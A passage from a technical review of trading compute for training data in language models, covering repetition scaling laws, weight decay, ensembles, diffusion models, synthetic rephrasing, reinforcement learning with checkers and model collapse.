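| Constant R* of 15.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Falling R* | 16 | 7 |
| Longer penalty law, standard weight decay | 5 | 8 |

The measurements rise with corpus size, as in the penalty law. When Yan and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the trend was about three times as steep, so it doesn't require the constant learning rate that the theorem assumes.

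Regularization may explain part of the conflict. Yan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. With 200 million tokens, their model had more parameters than unique tokens, so it probably overfitted early. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which helps most when the corpus is small. If so, both results could be correct for their own training methods, and the falling ceiling would be the better guide for a developer who tunes carefully. Nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same corpora.

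### A test at larger scale

A 2023 comparison used two runs with 8.7 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes used for two of the new laws. One run trained on fresh text and the other for four epochs over 44 billion tokens. The first column below gives each law's prediction for the extra loss from repetition in that comparison. The second gives the predicted effective data, as a multiple of the corpus, for a test that nobody has run, with 7 billion parameters and eight epochs over 140 billion unique tokens.

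| Law | Extra loss, existing comparison | Effective data, proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant R* | 0.7% | 6.6 |
| Short penalty law | 0.6% | 4.9 |
| Longer penalty law, standard weight decay | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Falling R* | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Three-term law | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Measured | 0.5% | |

The two simplest laws come closest to the gap that Muennighoff and colleagues measured, while those with a strong effect of scale predict a gap three to five times as large. This is some evidence against a steep decline in the value of the first few epochs as models grow. But it comes from only one pair of runs, and the constants in the penalty laws and the falling-R* law come from different text and training settings. Four epochs are also too few to locate the ceiling.

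The proposed test would separate the laws much better. The repeated run and a run on 1.1 trillion fresh tokens would each take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 33,000 hours on an H100 at 40% of its theoretical speed. Together, the two runs would need about a quarter of the chip time Qin and colleagues used for their whole study.

A single pair would still not show whether the corpus or the model caused any decline. To find out, researchers would have to vary the corpus at a fixed model size, then vary the model size with the corpus fixed. With more text and the same model, the fitted R* falls, while the penalty laws predict that repetition becomes more valuable. With a larger model and the same text, R* barely changes, while the penalty grows. They would also have to tune weight decay separately for each run, or they might mistake weak regularization for a limit on how much a model can learn from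 the text.

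## How far unlimited compute can stretch a fixed corpus

Weak regularization can be mistaken for a limit on what a model can learn, so the real limit has to be measured with every setting tuned. Let L*(U) be the lowest loss a developer can reach with U unique tokens and unlimited compute, across all model sizes, numbers of epochs and training settings. The data floor is the inverse of this function, giving the fewest unique tokens needed to reach a given loss.

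Nobody can measure L*(U) directly, because in a well-tuned recipe a larger model is always slightly better. Kim and colleagues instead train models of a few sizes, fit a curve that levels off, and use its asymptote as the estimate. Since a different recipe could do better, this estimate is an upper bound on L*(U).

### One large model or several smaller ones

Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each size. The best loss was 3.75.

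They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions.

The second term roughly halves each time the model doubles in size. At 1.4 billion parameters, it is below 0.04, which is the most that further enlarging a single model could take off the loss.

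An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different ordering of the text. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way reach a lower loss than the 3.43 asymptote for a single model of unlimited size, and the asymptote for an unlimited number of them is 3.34. Ensemble members work best with more training epochs and less weight decay than a model used on its own, and these settings lower the asymptote to 3.27. When both the number and the size of the models grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17.

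Averaging helps partly because of arithmetic. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.51 and 2.30, which average 1.41. The average of the two probabilities is 0.35, which has a loss of 1.05. This is lower because the loss rises steeply as the correct token's probability nears zero, and averaging raises the lower probability. An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, but this doesn't guarantee that it beats its best member.

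An ensemble can beat its best member, or a larger model, only if its members make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the data contain several features, each sufficient for most predictions. A single model tends to learn one feature and stop, because its training error is then low. A model with a different random start may learn a different feature. This would explain why members that overfit more, and are worse on their own, make a better ensemble. The measured loss above the asymptote also shrinks roughly as one over the number of members, as it would if averaging were removing noise, while the errors that all members share remain.

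### What the saving takes in compute

Kim and colleagues convert each loss into an amount of text by estimating how much data the standard recipe would need to match it. That recipe already repeats text for the best number of epochs, so these savings come on top of those from ordinary repetition. The compute figures below aren't in the paper. They are calculated as 6ND, counting twice as many epochs for each ensemble member as for a single model.

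| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Data saving | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| One model, unlimited size | 2.29× | unlimited |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Unlimited number and size | 5.17× | unlimited |

The headline data saving of 5.17 is the end of a fitted curve, and the largest measured saving is 3.75. Going from one model to five takes ten times the compute and raises the saving by a factor of 1.8. To reach the same loss as the single model, the ensemble would need 1.8 times less text, which also shortens each epoch, so it would use only 5.6 times the compute. The average exchange rate is therefore about ln 5.6 ÷ ln 1.8, or 3, if the savings hold on a slightly smaller corpus. That is much worse than the rates below 1 for ordinary repetition under the 2023 law, as expected once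 a developer has used up the options that need less compute.

An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member processes every token. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, avoids most of this extra running compute. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run the ensemble. The teachers were trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so they added no outside data, whereas another developer's model would have. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a clearly better student, with a loss of about 3.43.

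For their largest saving, they took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained on general text, and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

Much of that saving came from smaller batches rather than from compute replacing data. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original, larger batches. The ensemble may not have used much more compute than the full run. Training eight models for one epoch processes 32 billion tokens, so the ensemble used more compute only if its members trained for three epochs or longer. The saving applies only to the mathematical text,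 since all of these models also depend on Meta's original corpus.

### The record on 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to reach the lowest loss on held-out text by training on 100 million tokens of web text. Three tracks limit training time on a machine with eight H100 chips, and a fourth has almost no limit (the organisers initially capped it at 64 chips for a week).

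The table gives the records as of early May 2026. The last column shows how much text the reference runs would have needed to reach the same loss, as a multiple of the 100 million tokens. It is calculated with the contest's own method, which interpolates between reference runs on 100 million to 2 billion tokens.

| Track | H100-hours | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.0 | 3.332 | 4.4× |
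| 1 hour | 7.9 | 3.195 | 6.1× |
| 2 hours | 15.7 | 3.144 | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | 2,200 | 3.001 | 12.1× |

From the first row to the third, an 8-fold increase in compute raises the saving by a factor of 1.7. The next 140-fold increase raises it by a factor of 1.6. With the same adjustment for shorter epochs as before, the exchange rate is about 3 over the first increase and about 9 over the second.

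In *q0* (June 2026), Mandal, Berman and colleagues reached nearly the same loss with less compute, then improved on that loss. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so they did only two long training runs and saved a copy of the model every two epochs. After each save, they raised the learning rate sharply to push the model away from its current solution, then lowered it until the model settled into a new one. Each copy learned from the one before it as well as from the text. They used a small held-out sample to set each copy's weight in the average.

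Those weights fit the explanation of why ensembles work. When the method could keep only eight copies, just two of its choices were among the eight with the lowest individual loss. The other six were useful because they were right where other copies were wrong.

The model has 1.8 billion parameters, but 10 of its 30 layers run five times for each token, so it does about as much work as a model with 4.2 billion. Including the extra passes through the teacher copies, training for 256 epochs takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 560 H100-hours at 40% of the theoretical speed. That run reached a loss of 3.003, a 12-fold data saving. A 960-epoch run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and reached 2.987, a 12.9-fold saving. Both runs used the same method, so comparing them gives a fairly clean local exchange rate of about 17, with 3.75 times the compute yielding 7.6% more equivalent data. The loss can still fall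 a little below 2.987, but only with an extremely large amount of compute.

Mandal and colleagues report that they matched a conventional ensemble of eight models after 56 epochs instead of 256, a 4.6-fold reduction. The reduction in FLOP is nearer 2.6-fold, because the conventional models had no teacher and ran the repeated layers for only half of their training, so they used less compute per epoch on average.

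The average rate is lower when the comparison is a single pass over fresh text. According to Q Labs, an hour on the eight chips is about 100 times the compute of one reference epoch over the 100 million tokens, so a pass over 1.2 billion tokens would take about one H100-hour. The 256-epoch run used roughly 600 times as much compute with a twelfth of the text, an average rate of around 2.6. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues' best run on 100 million tokens replaced the same share of text at a rate of about 1, but the model it matched was much smaller and had a much higher loss.

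The 12.9-fold figure also includes ordinary progress in model design. After one epoch, the q0 model reaches a loss of 3.80, which the reference runs needed about 230 million tokens to match, so it has a 2.3-fold saving before any text repeats. If that advantage held at a billion tokens, repetition and ensembling together would account for only about 5.6-fold. It may not hold, because with so little text, much of the advantage could come from faster learning in the first few hundred updates. Design progress also affects the one-hour track, where the saving rose from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold between February and April while the time used rose by a quarter. Most of that gain came from changes such as a better activation function, which might well have helped the reference runs too.

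An ensemble is worth training only once a single model has stopped improving, so a developer with little spare compute should first train one model on repeated text. With a total budget of four epochs, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.37 from one model trained for all four, 3.50 from two models trained for two epochs each, and 3.69 from four models trained for one epoch each.

### Why diffusion models overtake ordinary ones

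An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model is trained to restore hidden tokens, using the remaining tokens on both sides. The share of tokens hidden is chosen at random for each training passage, from 0 to 100%. To write text, the model starts with everything hidden and fills it in over several steps.

This is an inefficient way to learn from fresh text. Only the hidden tokens, about half of them on average, give a training signal, and the model has to learn to predict in any order instead of just one. Earlier comparisons found that matching an ordinary model took up to 16 times as much compute, but they used every token only once.

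When training text repeats, an autoregressive model gets the same prediction problems in every epoch and can memorise the answers. A passage of L tokens gives it L problems, one for each position. A diffusion model predicts masked tokens, and the same passage can be masked in 2^L ways, so the model almost never gets the same problem twice. Many of these masking patterns teach nearly the same thing, so the real advantage is far smaller than their number suggests.

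*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal single-epoch models had losses of 10.65 for diffusion and 7.07 for autoregressive. With longer training, diffusion did better. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50. Fitting the 2023 repetition formula to these runs gives an R* of about 500 for diffusion and 31 for autoregressive models. The order of prediction seems to matter, since an autoregressive model trained on 16 different orderings of each passage came close to the diffusion result.

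Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with more text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, drawn from corpora of 0.5 billion to 96 billion unique tokens. Diffusion models pulled ahead within that budget only when the corpus had no more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens. Larger models crossed over earlier. In their largest comparison, they trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, using around 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per model. The diffusion model pulled ahead early in training on two coding benchmarks and only near the end on two others.

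They estimate that a diffusion model needs less than a third of the data, but that it takes over 100 times the training compute to reach its best performance. Together, those numbers would give an average exchange rate of 3 to 4. This is only a rough guide, because they come from different runs and the diffusion model's best performance is usually well above the ordinary model's. Diffusion models can also overfit. Ni and colleagues trained some for up to 1,000 epochs, and the loss eventually rose when the corpus was small enough and the model large enough.

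### How much of the gain is just regularization

Ordinary models can also be trained with randomly hidden tokens. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the components of diffusion training separately. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per run, and averaged each model's accuracy over six benchmarks.

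| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens hidden from the input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

The second method still predicts the next token from left to right, but with some earlier tokens missing. This change alone accounts for nearly all of the diffusion model's lead. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did better than diffusion. All five runs processed the same number of tokens, so the better results took no extra compute. Someone who compared only the first and third rows would credit diffusion with a gain that a standard setting can provide.

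Other tests of the same idea gave different results. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, hiding tokens from an ordinary model didn't lower its loss. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input and adding dropout each helped, but diffusion still did better. Their model had one parameter for every unique token, five times the ratio Gao and colleagues used, so it probably overfit more and needed more regularization than either measure supplied.

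An experiment by Xu, Wu and colleagues supports that reading. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they trained both kinds of model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens, first with the usual weight decay and then with the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend.

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
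| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's large lead disappears. The ordinary model's remaining lead doesn't mean much, because the diffusion model was trained with a weight decay chosen for the ordinary model, and its score is only an upper bound on its loss. The two were also about equal at 140 and 664 million parameters. So most of the published gap came from poor regularization of the ordinary models, and using 100 times the compute for diffusion looks hard to justify for a developer who can increase weight decay instead.

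Masking lowers the loss further even when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice in the same step, once complete and once with tokens masked, and added the two losses. This lowered the loss by only 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters but by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the larger gain is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text. The second pass roughly doubles the compute per step, so the exchange rate is about 1.6, better than for adding more models to an ensemble. However, the gain is small, and a developer can apply the method only once.

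### From millions of tokens to trillions

Nearly all of these results come from corpora that are tiny by frontier developers' standards. The largest corpus Kim and colleagues used had 1.6 billion tokens, while Qwen3's dataset has 36 trillion, over 20,000 times as many.

They do give a reason to expect the savings to last. For each recipe they estimated the best possible loss at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens, and fitted a curve E + B/U^β through the four values. The floors E came out between 1.89 and 1.96 and the exponents β between 0.23 and 0.24. If two recipes have the same floor and the same exponent, setting their losses equal gives

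data saving = (B_standard / B_new)^(1/β),

which doesn't depend on U. The combined recipe would then need about a fifth of the standard recipe's text at any scale, with a trillion tokens as much as with 200 million.

The estimated savings were above fivefold at all four sizes. But each of the combined recipe's four values is the asymptote of a curve fitted to other asymptotes, and Kim and colleagues expect the final fit to be noisy. The noise matters a great deal at a trillion tokens, where curves with a shared floor of 1.92 put the standard recipe at a loss of about 2.17 and the combined one at 2.09. That gap of 0.08 is hardly larger than the 0.07 spread in the fitted floors. If the combined recipe's true floor were 0.07 higher than the standard one's, the saving would almost disappear.

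The choice of formula matters as well. In the Chinchilla law, the terms for size and data are separate, so going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues trained 20 combinations of size and corpus with strong weight decay and found that larger models gain more from the extra text. They propose a law in which the two are joined:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

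Its typical error on their runs was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form, and it fitted Kim and colleagues' runs about five times as closely. Each equal-loss curve still has a minimum amount of data, because the data term stays in the bracket however large N becomes.

For an infinitely large model, the fitted law gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. Going from 200 million tokens to a trillion would then lower the loss by 59%, compared with 38% under the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their strongly regularized single models. Both curves fit small corpora well, but they give different estimates of how much more text would lower the loss at the scale that matters to developers. If the ceiling on repetition also falls as corpora grow, as in one of the 2026 laws, the savings would shrink further.

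Compute sets a nearer limit. Each member of the five-model ensemble had seven parameters per unique token and trained for 16 epochs. At the same proportions, compute grows with the square of the corpus size. A trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a few times the largest training run so far, and 36 trillion would take about 4 × 10³⁰, several thousand times that run. Diffusion models need no less compute. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, the compute at which diffusion overtakes a weakly regularized autoregressive model grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a trillion tokens. A developer with a specialised corpus of a few billion tokens can come close to the unlimited-compute case today, but one training on most of the public web cannot.

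## Text and practice generated by models

A developer can also use compute to generate new text. A model can paraphrase each document in a corpus, turn it into questions and answers, or attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This produces new tokens, but some of the information in them may come from outside the corpus.

### When generated text is bought with compute

Let W be the facts about the world, X the corpus, and Y the text that a developer makes from X alone. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

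I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. If a corpus never mentions the height of a certain mountain, no amount of paraphrasing will reveal it. If the writer is a model trained on other text, Z, then Y can contain anything in X or Z, and the limit rises to I(W; X, Z).

Generated text is a pure case of compute replacing data only if it was produced from nothing but the corpus and compute. Text from a model that paraphrases its own training corpus meets this condition, but text from a stronger model trained on other data doesn't. A program that checks answers may also bring in outside information, such as the rules of chess or arithmetic, but only a little. The rules fit on a page, and the program can use them to check as many games or sums as the developer's compute allows.

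Paraphrasing can still help a model, because the inequality concerns only how much information a text contains, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. Suppose one document places village A north of village B, and another places B north of C. A learner with unlimited compute could work out that A is north of C, but a small model may never connect the two facts. A rewrite that puts them together can help it.

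In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define a measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data. A rough version is the area between the training-loss curve and the final loss. Computation alone can increase this quantity. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from the rules and its own play. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, yet the finished model is large and plays better than any human. They warn that extracting more structure doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

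### Paraphrasing against repetition

For their paraphrasing runs, Qin and colleagues had SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables. Their saturation ceiling for paraphrasing is R* = e^30.50 × (U/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30), which falls much faster with scale than the ceiling for repetition. At 20 unique tokens per parameter it gives:

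| Parameters | R*, repetition | R*, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

At this ratio, paraphrasing is clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition for those above about 190 million. With less text per parameter, paraphrasing stays competitive up to larger model sizes.

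In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) ran that year's best test of generated text against repetition at larger model sizes. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal text, or 2 unique tokens per parameter. The baseline repeated this text until the model stopped improving. Their method, SynPro, adds rephrased documents and reformatted ones, such as question-and-answer pairs. They trained the generator to write well, stay faithful to the source, and produce text that the current model could still learn from. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the generator and added a new batch of generated text.

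SynPro gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as much effective data as repetition. The table compares these results with calculations from Qin and colleagues' law at the same ratio. All values are multiples of the original corpus.

| Parameters | Repetition, law | Repetition, measured | Paraphrasing, law | SynPro, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 13 | 8 | 41 | 43 |
| 1.1 billion | 9 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
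| 2 billion | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With so little text, the law also predicts an advantage for rewriting at 400 million parameters and a slight one at 1.1 billion. The value of rewriting falls with scale in both studies, but much more slowly in the measurements. One reason may be that SynPro combines rewriting with repetition, whereas Qin and colleagues' paraphrasing runs made only one pass over the originals and the rewrites. SynPro's generator also had extra training. Without it, the effective data at 400 million parameters dropped from 34 billion tokens to 14 billion.

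The measures also differ, since Qin and colleagues used held-out loss while Yu and Xiong estimated effective data from average accuracy on nine benchmarks, most of them sets of questions. Text in question-and-answer form could help a model with the format of a test as well as its content. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro scored higher than the run on fresh text on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (41.5% to 38.1%), but lower on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues a passage (49.2% to 52.6%). Format doesn't fully explain SynPro's results, though. When Yu and Xiong fine-tuned the SynPro and repetition models on the same instructions, SynPro's lead shrank only from 4.1 to 3.7 points. SynPro also had a lower loss than repetition on three held-out collections of ordinary text.

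### Where the writer's knowledge comes from

SynPro's default generator, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, was trained on trillions of tokens from outside the corpus, so the gain could come from knowledge it already had. Before the extra training, 57% of the documents it reformatted had answers that the source contradicted or didn't support, but afterward 96% were faithful to the source. Leaving out the reward for faithfulness cut the effective data from 34 billion tokens to 14 billion, so departing from the source did not help.

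In a more direct test, Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, which was trained on 800 million tokens of web text and then on a set of instructions. The effective data was 32 billion tokens, almost as much as with the outside generator, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a generator trained on more data. It may still depend on scoring models trained on more data, because this version kept the outside models that scored the rewrites, one of which was trained on labels from Google's Gemini.

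In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on pairs of related documents from the corpus, so that it could write a new document related to an existing one. They used no outside models to write the text because, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, improvement would be trivial with a more capable teacher. With a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens, the method consistently beat repeating the corpus at equal compute. It achieved a significant fraction of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. This is good evidence that a corpus contains usable information that ordinary training misses, including connections between documents.

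The often-cited speed-up of five to ten times comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on a mix of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text needed five to ten times fewer tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on ordinary web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained only on ordinary web text. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%.

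Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with fresh, unfiltered web pages rather than repeated text, and used an outside 7-billion-parameter model to do the rewriting. Their result therefore combines the benefits of varied wording and of cleaning up poor pages. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain.

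Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found an even lower threshold. In tests with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, one with 1 billion was usually enough to do the rewriting. Variety in the rewrites mattered more than neatness. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly, but about three quarters of its mathematics rewrites opened with the same word. SmolLM2 often left solutions unfinished, yet models trained on its output performed better. Developers can also use compute to recover some of the text that filters would discard, by rewriting it. A mixture of good web pages and rewritten low-quality ones scored 13.0 on the paper's benchmarks, compared with 11.8 for the good pages alone and 8.8 for the low-quality pages unrewritten.

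### The compute used for writing

Qin and colleagues leave the rewriter's compute out of their totals because rewriting can happen separately from training, but an exchange rate between compute and data has to include it. Reading or writing a token takes only a forward pass, which uses a third of the compute of training on that token at the same model size. If a rewrite is as long as its source, a rewriter with M parameters therefore uses about 2M/(3N) times as much compute as a model with N parameters needs to train on the rewrite once.

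With the 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, that ratio is about 23 for a 50-million-parameter model, about 2 at 600 million parameters and below 0.02 at 70 billion. So the uncounted compute is many times larger than the counted compute for the small models that clearly benefit from paraphrasing at 20 tokens per parameter. The same calculation reduces the speed-up for Kang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models from five- to tenfold in tokens to about two- to fourfold in compute. Developers can spread the compute for writing the text across all the models that train on it.

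The formula understates the chip time, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 H100-hours to generate FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on it once would take about 14,200 H100-hours at 40% of the chip's theoretical speed. Generating an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model took about 352,000 H100-hours.

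Yu and Xiong do report the total compute. Their 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro run took 614 H100-hours, including 118 for training and running the generator. A model trained on repeated text alone stopped improving after about 340 hours. Matching SynPro's accuracy with fresh text would take about 57 billion tokens and, at the speed of their training runs, about 500 hours. SynPro therefore used a 26th of the text and 1.2 times the compute, an average exchange rate of ln 1.2 ÷ ln 26, or about 0.06. That is far below the rates for repetition alone, but it leaves out the original training of the generator and the judges, and it holds benchmark accuracy constant instead of loss.

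### Practice with a checker

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. The program needs only the problem and its answer, and it catches most of the errors. The model writes new solutions each time, so the same problem keeps producing new training text.

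Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested how many times developers can reuse a problem by keeping the total amount of practice constant while reducing the number of mathematics problems. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Because the total stayed the same, training on one twenty-fifth as many problems required almost no extra compute. Repetition is much less effective under the 2023 law for ordinary text, where 25 epochs are worth only about 13 epochs of fresh text.

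The limit can vary widely between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared training on as few as 8 problems with training on up to 2,048. For Qwen models practising mathematics or science, the number of problems made almost no difference. With 8 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics test over 302 updates, practising each problem about 2,400 times. Llama-3.2-3B nearly reached its maximum training score after 55 updates and gained 11 points. It was memorising answers, often with reasoning that didn't support them, and needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

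Earlier training seems to explain the difference. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Math on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. When Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model more mathematical text and worked solutions before reinforcement learning, it too could learn from few problems. Qwen also needed more problems when it was trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. Much of the apparent data saving therefore depends on data the developer used earlier. The eight problems mostly bring out abilities the model already has in some form. This also fits earlier findings, cited by Rahman and colleagues, that random or wrong rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones.

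The most extreme cases use a single problem. In *CoScale-RL* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model made 512 attempts at one hard competition problem per update, and its success rate rose from about 2% to over 80%. The problem concerned a polygon with 24 sides, and a short program then produced eight more problems, with answers, by varying the number of sides between 26 and 40. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that practice on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. But practice in mathematics doesn't always transfer to other subjects. Tan and colleagues' models, trained on many mathematics problems, improved only slightly at programming, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

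When a program can generate the practice material, data hardly limits training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used two video games in which a program generates the levels, so nobody had to collect more of them for larger training runs. Laws fitted to small runs accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

Reusing a problem is safer than reusing a worked solution. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over 200 solutions gave better reasoning than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. But *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that the accuracy of a model trained repeatedly on the same solution texts fell from 95.4% to 86.0% after later training on everyday instructions. Models that had trained on fresh solutions, or had gone through their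 solutions only once, kept their accuracy. Mixing a few of the original solutions into the later training prevented some or all of the loss.

All this works only where a program can check the answer. A checker can confirm a proof or a winning position because the rules already determine the result. It can't confirm who won an election or what a new drug does unless someone supplies those facts. Checking can still help with less formal text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of generated examples was much more useful than an unchecked one, and sometimes more useful than the full human-written dataset. But if an outside checker has information that the corpus lacks, its selections add information, just as an outside writer's text does.

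### Model collapse

When each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, errors can build up, and rare content disappears first. A word that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-token sample, and a model trained only on that sample has no examples of the word to learn from. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that model collapse depends on whether the original data is kept. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original for training the next model. The loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to them.

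The same difference has been proved for linear regression. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, each adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its noise shifts the result only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If each generation instead trains on a larger dataset that is entirely synthetic, the error grows more slowly but still without limit.

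Accumulation only partly solves the problem. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and stability also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the dataset. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a result in which the final model was stable but worse than one trained only on the real data, because synthetic data had come to dominate the mixture.

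Part of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means that error keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, models can have collapsed even if error is stable across the series, or after a single round of training. This definition is also closer to what an exchange rate measures, since it takes extra compute to make up for a generated token being worth less than a fresh one.

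In a single round of training on generated text, the results depend heavily on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased web pages. Textbook-style documents, which a model wrote from keywords or outlines instead of full source texts, led to clearly higher losses when used alone and often did harm even when mixed with other text.

A developer who is short of text has no reason to discard the originals, so the worst case is easy to avoid. SynPro kept the originals in the training set and added each new batch of rewrites to the earlier ones. Dropping the earlier batches cut the effective data from 34 billion tokens to 18 billion. The rewrites were still somewhat more predictable than the human text, and three rounds of generation are too few to know whether that gap would keep growing.

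## Ways in which data can stand in for compute

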